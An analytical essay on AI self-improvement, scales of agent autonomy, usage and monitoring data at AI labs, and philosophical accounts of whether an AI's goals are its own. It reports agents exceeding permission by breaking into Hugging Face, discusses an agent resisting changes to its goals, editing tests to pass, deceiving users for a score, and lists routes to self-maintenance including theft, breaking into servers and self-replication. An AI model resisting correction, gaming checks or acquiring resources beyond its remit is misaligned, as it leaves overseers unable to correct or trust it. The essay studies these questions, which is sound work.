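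Chalmers allowed that something might interrupt the process, such as a disaster or a decision to stop. The third step relies on the premise of proportionality, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. For example, if people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, it can build one 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. After 25 generations, the latest machine would be about 11 times as intelligent as the people who built the first one.

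The premise specifies how much each generation gains, but not how long a generation takes. If each takes a year, intelligence grows by a steady 10% a year. If the first takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into two years. Chalmers's conclusion is compatible with slow progress, so anyone who warns that AI will suddenly leave humans behind needs to add a premise about time. "10% more intelligent" also needs a scale on which percentages are meaningful, which the Epoch index can't provide.

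The philosopher David Thorstad replied that such growth is much harder to sustain than the argument assumes. Discoveries tend to get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, and a shortage of one input can hold back progress even when the others are plentiful. Genewein and colleagues cite him when they call sustained hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising, a strong assumption. There is good evidence that discoveries tend to get harder. Cunningham and colleagues report that, in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort.

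Suppose each generation's percentage gain is half the previous one's. If the first machine is 10% more intelligent than people, the next gains 5%, the one after that 2.5%, and intelligence levels off at about 21% above the human starting point. That would make the third step of Chalmers's argument false. But if the first gain is 100%, the same halving rule leads to a machine nearly five times as intelligent as people. Thorstad's objection is strong against endless acceleration but weaker against a burst of progress that stops well above human level, because diminishing returns alone don't determine how high the limit is.

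### Measuring the feedback

Whether AI research gets harder faster than AI speeds it up is partly an empirical question. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models it with three quantities: how much improvements in AI raise research productivity, how quickly further improvement gets harder, and how long an improvement takes to feed back into research. The delay matters because a strong effect that takes years would feel quite different from the same effect arriving in a week.

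Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would accelerate if the number of human researchers and the computing power for training stopped growing. They call this a "self-sustaining acceleration". It requires more than a one-off speed-up, since a company could use AI to double its rate of progress and then stay at that rate. It also doesn't follow from AI doing all the research, because the research might get harder just as quickly. In simplified form, the condition is:

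return to research × effect of AI on research effort × effect of algorithms on AI > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that a 1% change in another produces.

- The return to research is how much algorithmic efficiency eventually rises for each 1% of extra research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues put it at 1.
- The effect of algorithms on AI is 6.5, which means that 1% more efficient algorithms raise the Epoch index by 0.065 points.
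- The effect of AI on research effort is the unknown. With the other two values, the product exceeds 1 only if each extra point on the index raises research effort by at least 15%.

A rough estimate of the productivity gain per point comes from comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which may not have made engineers any more productive, with models that score 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that AI had made them four times as productive. Compounded over 16 points, that is about 9% a point. At that rate, a 1% improvement in algorithms would lead to a further 0.6%, then about 0.35%, and the effect would die away. To reach the threshold of 15% a point, engineers would have needed roughly a tenfold gain.

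Cunningham and colleagues say the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and METR's survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. The same arithmetic with those figures gives 2% to 4% per point. But 9% is an average over a period when the effect was probably rising, so the effect of the latest models may be larger.

The threshold is just as uncertain. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate, and research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7% per point. An effect of 9% would then be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. But research effort may now be growing faster too, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power spent on running coding models rose 100-fold in six months. The calculation helps show what to measure, but it is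 only weak evidence that the acceleration hasn't started.

Cunningham and colleagues also mention evidence of a lead at one task and of a rise in output, both of which are easy to mistake for measures of how fast models improve. An Anthropic comparison found that Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in mid-2026 as in 2024.

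An acceleration might also be confined to some abilities. AI may get much better at tasks a computer can mark, such as making code run faster, without improving much at messier work. Or the acceleration could stall at a part of the process that AI can't improve. If training a model takes two steps that use equal computing power, cutting one to almost nothing only about doubles the overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations "growth spurts" and think they are likely.

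Forecasts of AI building AI don't always predict faster progress. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of predicting events) gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system could autonomously build its own successor by the end of 2028. The superforecasters and Clark could all be right, because an AI might replace human researchers without improving AI any faster than they could have.

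## Stating what a system does without people

When Jack Clark forecasts that an AI system could autonomously build its own successor, he doesn't specify which people the system would do without. The forecast could mean that agents design and train the new model while staff approve the budget and watch the results. On a stricter reading, the system would also do without the technicians who run the data centre, which would be far harder.

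### Independent of whom, and for what

The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi treated autonomy as a relation in which a system X is independent of Y with respect to Z. Y is whoever might otherwise direct or support the system, and Z is a task or a resource. "The agent is autonomous" leaves out Y and Z, while "The agent can edit the website's code without a programmer approving each change" specifies both.

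A University of Queensland law guide, *Autonomy* (2020), applies the same idea to aircraft. A simple autopilot that holds course and altitude makes an aircraft autonomous in flight. A better one that plots a route around obstacles makes it autonomous in navigation too, and some systems can also land the plane. People still load, refuel and maintain it. Calling the whole aircraft autonomous is therefore shorthand for saying that it can perform certain functions alone, which someone has judged to be the ones that matter.

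Y doesn't have to be a person. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. The user is the person or AI that makes the initial request. If one agent gives work to a second and approves every step, the second has very little autonomy from its user, even if no human has looked at any of the work. A company could therefore truthfully report that all of its thousand agents work under supervision, even if most of the supervisors are agents.

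Independence also comes in degrees, and the Queensland guide describes measuring it by how often a human has to step in or by how general the human's instructions are. A pilot who can say "fly from Melbourne to Brisbane" leaves more decisions to the aircraft than one who has to specify coordinates, altitudes and speeds. The two measures can give different results. For example, a pilot who types in a long list of coordinates before take-off and then does nothing more has stepped in only once, but has made most of the decisions.

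### What a system could do, may do and does

Even with all three blanks filled in, "autonomous" can describe what a system is able to do alone, what people allow it to do alone, or what it actually does alone. Published definitions differ. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes autonomy as a capacity to operate without external guidance. Feng and colleagues treat it as a design decision. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) treats it as a feature of a particular deployment that depends on the model, the product and the user together.

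In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026) rate a system's capability and permission on separate scales. One of their examples is a system that finds and repairs gaps in the company's drilling data. A supervising agent sends requests to more specialised agents, which locate a gap, work out its cause and start a job to fill it. Zheng and colleagues rate the system's capability at 4 out of 5 because it can plan and complete the whole process from a general goal. But they permit it to run only at Level 3, where a person monitors it and approves consequential actions, because a badly chosen repair job could corrupt other data.

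A second ExxonMobil system helps engineers review about 20,000 field reports a year. It has a capability of 3 but permission to act at Level 2, so it can only give advice. Engineers can't undo installing the wrong equipment down a well, and a mistake could injure someone.

What a system does in practice can differ from both what it is able to do and what it is permitted to do. If users click "approve" without reading, an agent that is officially supervised is effectively unsupervised. Agents can also exceed their permission, as those that broke into Hugging Face did. And people can permit more than a system can do well. Zheng and colleagues' procedure prevents this by using the capability rating as an upper limit on the permission. That rule is sensible, but other companies don't have to adopt it.

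Claims about a system's ability, its permissions and its use in practice each need their own evidence. METR's time horizons are evidence about ability, a company's access rules are evidence about permission, and only records of use can show what happens in practice. For claims about danger, small differences in permission may matter less than they seem to. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money alone with one that needs a user's approval first. The second agent might pass a safety test because it fails to earn money when nobody is there to approve. But if approval takes only one click, the two agents pose similar risks.

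### The scales, and one agent on all of them

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT published a ten-level scale of automation in a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. At Level 1 the human does everything. At Level 5 the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the human approves, and at Level 7 it acts and then tells the human. At Level 10 it decides whether to act and whether to tell anyone. Later scales mostly leave out what the machine reports to people, although people can hardly correct an action they don't know about.

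Morris and colleagues' "Levels of AGI" has separate scales for autonomy and performance. The autonomy scale runs from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as an agent, which is full autonomy. Greater ability makes the higher levels possible, but people can still choose a lower level.

Feng and colleagues name their five levels of autonomy after the user's role. To show that autonomy is a design choice, they follow one request through every level, keeping the model, tools and computer the same. In the request, the user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

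| Level | User's role | How the work goes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms, summarises reports on request and completes lines of code. |
| 2 | Collaborator | They agree on a plan and divide it up. The agent reads reports while the user analyses data, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user which topics to explore. The user can comment or pause it but can't take over. |
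| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck or needs approval, for example to get a password or confirm the report's format. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent produces the whole report. The user can read its activity log and switch it off, but can't redirect it. |

The example is convincing evidence that the same system can operate at any level. But the test Feng and colleagues propose for assigning a level still depends on the system's ability. Testers would first run the agent without a user. If its success rate fell below a chosen threshold, they would run it again with approvals, then with advice, and so on. The agent's level would be the one at which it reached the threshold with the least help.

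Suppose an agent never asks for help and succeeds at 60% of its tasks. It is at Level 5 with a threshold of 50% but at a lower level with a threshold of 80%, even though its design hasn't changed and it would still run unattended. The test measures how much help an agent needs to do well, so an agent that needs help but carries on without it would get a low autonomy rating, though it may be the most worrying kind.

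In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues score an agent's impact and oversight by inspecting the code that controls it, without running it. This is cheaper and safer, but Feng and colleagues object that code doesn't show how users and agents interact. For instance, it wouldn't show that a user approves everything.

Epoch AI's scale for AI research tasks runs from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) uses an older scale with three levels. A Level 1 system achieves the objectives people set, a Level 2 system also adapts to changes around it, and a Level 3 system develops its own objectives. Level 3 therefore adds a different sense of autonomy, choosing one's own goals, to a scale that starts with carrying out tasks.

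To compare the scales, imagine that a programmer tells a coding agent to fix a fault in a shop's online checkout. The agent plans the work, edits the code and runs tests without asking. It stops only to request a missing password and to get approval before the new code goes live. Placing it on each scale takes some judgement, but these levels seem reasonable:

| Scale | What the scale grades | The coding agent's level |
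|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | who chooses and carries out an action, and what the computer reports | 7 of 10 for editing, 5 of 10 for going live |
| Morris and colleagues | how a person and an AI share the work | 4 of 5 |
| Feng and colleagues | the user's role | 4 of 5 |
| Zheng and colleagues, capability | what the system can do | 4 of 5 |
| Zheng and colleagues, permission | what the organisation allows | 3 of 5 |
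| Epoch AI | how much of a task the AI does | 4 of 5 |
| Adewumi and colleagues | whether the system adapts and sets its own objectives | 2 of 3 |

The agent gets a 4 on several scales, but the number doesn't always mean the same thing. The user approves consequential actions at Feng and colleagues' Level 4, while nobody approves individual actions, even irreversible ones, at Zheng and colleagues' permission Level 4. A manager who read "Level 4" in a supplier's brochure and assumed the wrong scale could end up without the approval step they expected.

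The same change can also affect an agent's ratings differently on each scale. If the programmer now has to approve every command the agent runs, its capability stays at 4. Its permission stays at 3, because that level already covers actions that need human approval. But its rating on Feng and colleagues' scale drops well below 4, because they count an agent as having low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action.

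### How much people leave to coding agents

The February 2026 Anthropic study has some of the best data on how agents are used in practice. It covers Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and a sample of 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. For Claude Code, the researchers measured how long each turn lasted, from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user.

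The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds. In early January 2026, one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes. That threshold had been under 25 minutes about three months earlier, and it has fallen slightly since January, perhaps because the number of users doubled between then and mid-February. One could therefore defend saying that Claude Code worked alone for 45 seconds or for 45 minutes that winter, depending on which figure is used.

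Anthropic acknowledges that turn length is a rough measure of autonomy. One of its models has a fast mode that produces output 2.5 times as quickly. In that mode, a 45-minute turn might take as little as 18 minutes, so the agent would look less autonomous even though the user had done nothing differently.

A longer turn isn't necessarily better, either. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) describes an OpenAI demonstration in which two models had to build a job-search website for someone changing careers. The older model worked for 13 minutes and 15 seconds without asking a question and delivered a finished site. GPT-6 Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person was moving into. By turn length, the older model was about 40 times as autonomous, but it had to guess something the user could have told it. OpenAI sells the model and chose this single task, so the demonstration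 doesn't show how often Astra asks useful questions.

Claude Code's default settings require the user to approve each action. New users switched to approving everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic attributes this to people no longer checking each step in advance and instead watching for trouble. That is plausible, although experienced users may also set harder tasks that need more correction. The data also don't show whether experienced users were watching closely or were away during the 91% of turns they didn't interrupt.

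Among the actions of other companies' agents, 73% appeared to involve a human in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common in more complex work, at 67% of actions on the most complex tasks and 87% on the simplest. Claude classified the actions, and when the researchers checked, they found it had sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so they treat the human-involvement figures as upper bounds. But they saw each action in isolation, so they would have missed a person who reviewed the finished work later. Some of the riskiest-looking actions were probably tests. The actions all came from one company's customers, and nearly half were in software engineering.

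Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people currently give them. One piece of evidence is that the longest turns grew steadily and didn't jump whenever a new model came out, which suggests that users' trust and habits mattered as well as ability. Anthropic also contrasts its 42-minute figure for the longest turns with METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. This comparison is much weaker evidence, because METR's figure is how long the work would take a person, while Anthropic's is how long the agent ran. Anthropic says the two aren't directly comparable, so the difference can't show how much ability is going unused.

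### AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude does. The index uses Epoch AI's scale. At Level 3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At Level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at Level 3 or above. None of the measured work was at Level 5, where the AI would find a problem, decide how to solve it, and build, test and deploy the solution without a human.

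So "leads" means that a person set the goal and supervised the work. For more than 64% of the research, Claude was still collaborating under close direction. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* uses "drives", which is easier to mistake for working without people. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* states that Anthropic isn't claiming Claude can independently build its successor.

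The figure, which rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, is less solid than a count of merged code would be. Anthropic estimated it from internal records such as Slack messages, and there is no standard method for this. The company used its own models to make the ratings and acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work. The result also depends on how research is divided into tasks and how much weight each task gets. Epoch's list has more than sixty tasks, in categories that include deciding what to study, building software and communicating results, according to Envisioning. Giving more weight to building software than to deciding what to study could raise the total without any change in what Claude does. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators with access to its internal systems, who could check both the ratings and the weights.

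The same announcement describes how Anthropic supervises its agents. About 30,000 of them were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that an automatic monitor checks every action before it happens. In August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000. A second system reviews records of the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 of them a week, of which about 50 reach human reviewers.

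Business Today adds that the second system flags one or two records in every thousand. That implies 50 to 100 million records a week, of which this process sends roughly one in every one to two million to a person. The researchers who assigned the work may look at many more. Still, these numbers fit the claim that "100% of actions are monitored", but not the claim that "humans review the agents' actions".

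OpenAI said the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that over half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention. If that figure covers the same tasks as OpenAI's 35% success rate for this range, the agents succeeded without help on fewer than 18 in every 100. A success rate that includes tasks completed with human help shows that the agents are useful to researchers, but it overstates how well they work alone.

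### What an AI would need to keep itself running

"Running itself" can also mean self-maintenance, where a system secures the money, computing power, energy and repairs it needs to keep running without human help. The table below lists what a system would need and what people would still supply even if its developer stopped helping.

| Need | How a system might get it | What people still supply |
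|---|---|---|
| Money | trading, selling things, paid work or theft | customers, banks and payment services |
| Computing power | renting servers or breaking into them | data centres and the staff who run them |
| Access | opening accounts or obtaining passwords | identity checks and signatures on contracts |
| Software upkeep | writing and fixing its own code | review of the changes, at least inside companies |
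| Electricity and cooling | paying for them as part of a server's rent | power stations, grids and repair crews |
| Chips and spare parts | buying them | mines, factories and transport |
| Physical repairs | hiring technicians | the technicians |

AI is furthest along in software upkeep, but people remain part of it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude produces more code. Lack of access is a more ordinary obstacle. In Anthropic's February study, requests for missing passwords, tokens or permissions accounted for 12% of the times Claude Code stopped itself. There is less evidence that AI can earn money without people. In the same study, Anthropic found agents whose task appeared to be trading cryptocurrency for profit, but it couldn't tell whether any of the trades were real.

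Money could buy most of the other things in the table, as long as people are willing to sell them. A system that earned enough to rent its own servers would no longer depend on its developer, but it would still depend on power companies, chip factories and technicians. Independence from humanity as a whole would require machines to do the physical work of a large part of the economy. Anyone who says that an AI "could sustain itself" should specify whether they mean independence from its developer or from humanity.

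Anyone who claims that a system can operate without people should also say for how long. Servers can run for years on the chips they already have, so a system might last a month without a chip factory but not a decade.

A system that depends on people isn't necessarily under their control. A power company could cut off the data centre it supplies, but it may not know what is running there, and the cut would also affect every other customer in the building. Turing's idea of turning off the power works only if somebody knows which supply to cut and is willing to accept the disruption.

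Self-replication, in which a system copies itself to other computers and runs there, would make it harder to switch off. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported that models' success rates on its tests of the skills involved had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The institute ran the tests in simplified environments and considered models unlikely to succeed under real conditions. The 60% figure is a year old, so it may understate what current models can do in the same tests. Even a successful copy would need somebody's computer, electricity and money, so self-replication is only one part of self-maintenance.

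### Shops run by AI

A small business is a good test of self-maintenance because it has to earn at least as much as it spends. Anthropic and the AI testing company Andon Labs ran such a test in 2025, called Project Vend, in which a Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. The shop lost money, partly because office staff talked the model into discounts and it sold some goods below cost. In a later phase, with newer models and better tools, the shop largely stopped losing money.

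Even if the shop had made a profit, it would have depended on people in most respects. Humans restocked the shelves, and Anthropic supplied the room, the electricity and its own employees as customers. The experiment mainly tested whether the model could make a shopkeeper's decisions.

A larger attempt in San Francisco did worse. According to Huxiu, a shop that an AI ran on its own lost $62,000 in its first four months. It fell behind on the rent, and the AI granted employees leave without proper consideration. Huxiu blames the AI's poor judgement, and both of these failures support that explanation. The loss alone is weaker evidence, since new shops run by people often lose money at first. A fair test would compare the AI with human managers who started with the same premises, stock and budget.

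The San Francisco shop was highly autonomous in terms of permission, because its owners let an AI make decisions that a manager would normally make. But it was not self-maintaining, because it relied on human employees and lost $15,500 a month. It could stay open only while somebody else covered the losses or its creditors were willing to wait.

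## Judging whether a system's goals are its own

The AI that ran the shop in San Francisco could make a manager's decisions, but its owners had decided to open a shop. Moral philosophers are concerned with autonomy as self-government, which means adopting, endorsing or revising one's own goals. Totschnig (2020) points out in *Fully Autonomous AI* that engineers who call a machine autonomous usually assume that someone has given it a fixed goal, and mean only that it can choose how to pursue that goal.

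A person or system can be self-governing without being able to act unsupervised, and vice versa. A prisoner may need permission for nearly everything and still have their own convictions. An AI agent could run for months without supervision while pursuing a goal that somebody typed in.

### Three accounts of self-government

Philosophers disagree about what makes a goal someone's own. To compare their accounts, suppose the coding agent that has to fix a shop's online checkout could edit the tests to pass without fixing the fault. It leaves the tests alone and explains that passing off broken code as working would be dishonest. Is honesty the agent's own goal, or only its developer's?

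Immanuel Kant held that people govern themselves when they act on a law they give themselves. They adopt a principle because they can will that everyone should act on it, not because they will gain by it or because an authority told them to. Kant's example of someone who falls short is a shopkeeper who never overcharges inexperienced customers, but only because honesty is good for business.

By Kant's test, the agent's honesty is its own only if it is honest because it recognises honesty as a principle for everyone. What the agent says about why it is honest is poor evidence of this, since training may have produced the explanation and the behaviour separately. If the agent stayed honest both when testers offered it a higher score for cheating and when they ordered it to cheat, they could rule out score-seeking and simple obedience, but not a trained habit unrelated to the principle. They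 would still need to find out whether reasoning about the principle causes the agent's honesty. Some Kantians would add that a trained program can't have a will at all, and no behavioural test would settle that.

Harry Frankfurt proposed a less demanding account in 1971. People have desires, such as wanting a drug, and also desires about which of their desires should move them to act. An unwilling addict craves the drug but doesn't want to act on that craving. When he takes the drug anyway, he acts on a desire that he doesn't accept as his own. A willing addict has the same craving and is glad to act on it. Frankfurt used the word "wanton" for someone who doesn't care which of their desires they act on.

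The coding agent passes Frankfurt's test if it prefers being moved by honesty to being moved by the wish for a high score. A language model can easily write that it has this preference, so the answer depends on whether the preference is real enough to affect what the agent does. One could check by letting the agent edit the instructions that its harness loads at the start of every session. If it added a rule against tampering with tests and then cheated less, the preference would at least have had an effect. If it added the rule and kept cheating, it might resemble the unwilling addict, or it might just have learned to write what people like to read.

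John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published their account in 1998 to explain moral responsibility, but it also works as a test of self-government. They require people to act through a mechanism, such as ordinary deliberation, that responds to reasons. People using it must recognise a sensible pattern of reasons and, in at least some circumstances, act differently when they have a good reason to. They must also have made the mechanism their own by coming to see themselves, on good evidence, as agents whose choices affect the world and whom others may fairly praise or blame.

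Responding to reasons is the easiest of these conditions to test. For example, testers could tell the coding agent that one of the tests is faulty, which would be a good reason to edit it. The agent should then behave differently, but it shouldn't do so merely because someone has reworded the request. Many current agents would probably pass in familiar cases.

Ownership is harder to establish, because an agent can apologise for a bug without seeing itself as responsible. It's also unclear whether the mechanism is the trained model alone or the model together with its harness and instructions. If it includes the instructions, a company that rewrites them gives the agent a different mechanism, which the agent would also have to make its own.

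### Whether a rational agent would change its final goal

Unlike these accounts, Totschnig's requires an agent to be able to change its deepest goals. He holds that an agent with a fixed goal isn't fully autonomous, even if it chooses all its own methods. This conflicts with a common view in AI safety that a rational agent would keep its final goal, meaning whatever it pursues for its own sake.

Suppose an agent wants as many paperclips as possible. It expects to make a million paperclips if it keeps this goal, and a million staples but no paperclips if it lets somebody change its goal to staples. It judges both futures by its current goal, so it refuses the change.

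The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, explained the view using a utility function, which gives each outcome a number according to how much the agent wants it. He said AIs "will want to preserve their utility functions" because the way to do well by your own standard is "to maximize your utility, not some other utility". He imagined a book-loving agent that an arsonist persuades to burn books, so that it works against everything it used to want. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, which gives it "a present instrumental reason to prevent alterations of its final goals".

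Totschnig describes his opponents as believing that a rational agent will never change its final goal, but Omohundro and Bostrom both allow exceptions. Omohundro mentions an agent that adds a desire for revenge and shows others that it has done so, to deter attacks. Bostrom's examples include an agent that makes keeping its promises a final goal so that others will trust it, and one that drops part of a goal because it takes too many resources to store. Bostrom also notes that people let their values drift, as when someone decides to have a child and expects to come to love it. Most of these changes serve something the agent already wants, whereas Totschnig is interested in an agent that changes its goal because it has come to think the old one was mistaken.

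He begins with two quick objections to the goal-preservation view that he considers inconclusive. People do change their ultimate goals, as when a political activist gives up her cause to devote herself to her family. Defenders of the view can reply that human minds are too messy to have had a single final goal to begin with. It also seems unintelligent never to reconsider a goal, but they can reply that this is a human idea of intelligence, which a machine need not share. Totschnig's main argument runs as follows:

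1. The goal-preservation view assumes that what an agent wants is separate from what it believes. It could then learn anything about the world and still want the same thing.
2. But an agent has to understand its goal in terms of its beliefs. A paperclip maximiser would have to decide whether a bent wire still counts as a paperclip once it has used up all the paper and everyone who might clip it.
3. More precise wording wouldn't solve this. The definition of a metre relies on the concepts of light, a vacuum and a second, and on the physics behind them. If the physics turned out to be wrong, the agent would have to reinterpret any goal stated in metres. We would have the same trouble with a goal that mentioned phlogiston, a substance that early chemists thought burning things released.
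4. An AI with a general understanding of the world would also understand what goals are. It would know that a goal has authority only if some value or principle supports it.
5. It would therefore pursue a goal only if it judged the goal valid by values it recognised, and it might reject the one its makers gave it.

Totschnig concludes that the fear of a paperclip maximiser is unfounded, and so is the hope of keeping a human-level or superhuman AI under control. He claims that a fully autonomous AI is possible, but not that anyone could build one today.

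The weak point is the move from step 4 to step 5. An agent could know that goals are supposed to have a justification and not care whether its own has one, just as a stamp collector can admit that stamps don't matter and go on collecting. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, and an agent could have that skill without caring whether its ends are justified. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be very good at planning, for example by scheduling painful dental work for Tuesdays. Totschnig could insist that such an agent doesn't really understand what a goal is, but the agent could still be extremely capable, so the paperclip maximiser would still be possible.

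Steps 2 and 3 are more convincing. Bostrom accepts that an agent may have to translate its goal when its picture of the world changes. Sometimes the translation is obvious. Someone who wanted what the chemist Joseph Priestley called "dephlogisticated air" could still want the same gas, oxygen, after learning that phlogiston doesn't exist. But a goal like "serve humanity" has many possible translations, and the people who wrote it can't be sure which one the agent will choose. That is a good reason to doubt that careful wording will keep an AI under control, though it gives little support to Totschnig's claim that the AI is self-governing, because an AI that misinterprets the goal it was given is still trying to follow it.

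Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, object to goal preservation in a different way. They argue that an agent that abandons its goal isn't failing to take the means to that goal, because it no longer has it. An agent that has switched from making paperclips to making staples isn't doing badly at anything it wants. However, the agent decides whether to switch while it still wants paperclips, and it can foresee that switching will leave it with no paperclips. So even if abandoning a goal breaks no rule of rationality, an agent that plans ahead would still usually avoid it.

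In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a commentary on Totschnig, the computer scientist Louise Dennis (2020) points out that no agent can predict the results of its actions perfectly, so an agent might change its goal by accident. Real systems may also settle for a good enough plan when finding the best one would take too long. A paperclip agent that accepts any plan yielding at least 1,000 paperclips might make 1,000 and then let someone switch it to staples. Goals may therefore change in practice even if the goal-preservation view is right about ideal agents. But an accidental change of goal isn't self-government, just as a change of character caused by a head injury isn't.

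Dennis also doubts that a fixed goal rules out full autonomy. An agent whose unchangeable goal was to serve humanity could make paperclips until there were enough and then find something more useful to do. Frankfurt's account supports her, because under it a parent who can't stop caring about their child, and doesn't want to, is no less self-governing.

### Whether an autonomous machine would have to be ethical

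People often assume that a machine with goals of its own would be more dangerous. Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, argue on Kantian grounds that it would have to be ethical:

1. An action is autonomous only if the agent's reasons can explain it.
2. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
3. Ethical principles are simply conditions that reasons must meet in order to be coherent.
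4. So an autonomous action can't be unethical.

Step 1 separates actions from other behaviour. Chemistry and biology are enough to explain why a mosquito bites. They may also explain why someone with hiccups holds their breath, but a further explanation is that the person has heard it helps and wants the hiccups to stop.

The argument depends most heavily on step 3. Hooker and Kim hold that whether a reason is valid can't depend on who has it, so whoever acts on a reason has to accept it for everyone in the same position. Suppose a machine lies whenever deceiving people is convenient. If everyone did that, nobody would believe the lies, so the machine's policy would defeat its own purpose. Some lies pass this test. Hooker and Kim give the example of office workers who told the Nazi police that they didn't know where Anne Frank's family was. The workers wanted to avoid giving the family away,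 and would have succeeded even if everyone in their position lied and the police believed none of them.

Another of their principles forbids interfering with other agents' plans, because anyone who does so has to accept the same interference with their own. They think this would stop autonomous machines from taking over. The principle still allows a robot to pull you out of the way of a car you haven't seen, since your plan was to cross only if the road was clear.

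It isn't obvious that wrongdoing has to be incoherent. A machine might accept the rule that the strong may overrule the weak, even though a stronger machine might later overrule it. Hooker and Kim would say that the machine was both endorsing and rejecting its own plans. But a chess player accepts a rule that lets her opponent take her queen without deciding to lose it, and the machine could likewise accept its rule without rejecting its plans.

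Even if the argument works, it is less reassuring than the paper's title suggests. Hooker and Kim would call a machine that deceived people for convenience merely independent of human control, not truly autonomous, so it wouldn't be a counterexample. They accept that independent machines can be dangerous, and they want designers to ensure that any such machine is autonomous too. It would then have to be able to give a coherent reason for everything it does and test that reason against ethical principles, which they call "an extremely daunting challenge". Their conclusion follows from how they define "autonomous", so it doesn't predict how the systems that companies build will behave.

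The computer scientists Michael Luck and Mark d'Inverno define autonomy without reference to ethics. In their 1995 definition, which Hooker and Kim quote, an autonomous agent's goals are "generated from within rather than adopted from other agents", and they come from the agent's motivations. By their 2001 definition, an agent is autonomous if it has at least one motivation, which can be any desire or preference that leads it to generate goals and affects how it pursues them. Hooker and Kim imagine a care robot that cooks its owner's cat for dinner. If one of the robot's own motivations produced that plan, the robot is autonomous by Luck and d'Inverno's definition.

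The accounts differ most clearly over an agent that deceives its users to get a high score, can state its reasons and, on reflection, is glad to act this way.

| Account | Is the goal of a high score the agent's own? |
|---|---|
| Kant, as Hooker and Kim interpret him | no, because its reasons couldn't hold for everyone |
| Frankfurt | yes, because it endorses the desire it acts on |
| Fischer and Ravizza | yes, if it responds to reasons and has made its way of deciding its own |
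| Totschnig | only if it could give the goal up after judging it invalid |
| Luck and d'Inverno | yes, if one of its own motivations produced the goal |

### Whether designed goals can be a system's own

Some philosophers think nothing a machine does could make its goals its own, because people designed it. Popa argues in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that an AI system can pursue goals and even set some, but only as steps towards goals that people chose. One of her examples is a program that monitors users' mental health. It may learn for itself what counts as a warning sign and may overestimate the risk of self-harm when the evidence is unclear. But that caution makes sense only because its designers wanted to encourage people to seek help. If the program fails a patient, Popa would hold the designers responsible, and possibly the doctors who thought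 it suitable.

The usual reply is that people didn't choose their starting goals either, so if a goal that came from outside can't be someone's own, people have no goals of their own. Evolution gave people hunger and fear, and their upbringing supplied much of the rest. Hooker and Kim quote the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, who says that genes, upbringing and society restrict what we can choose.

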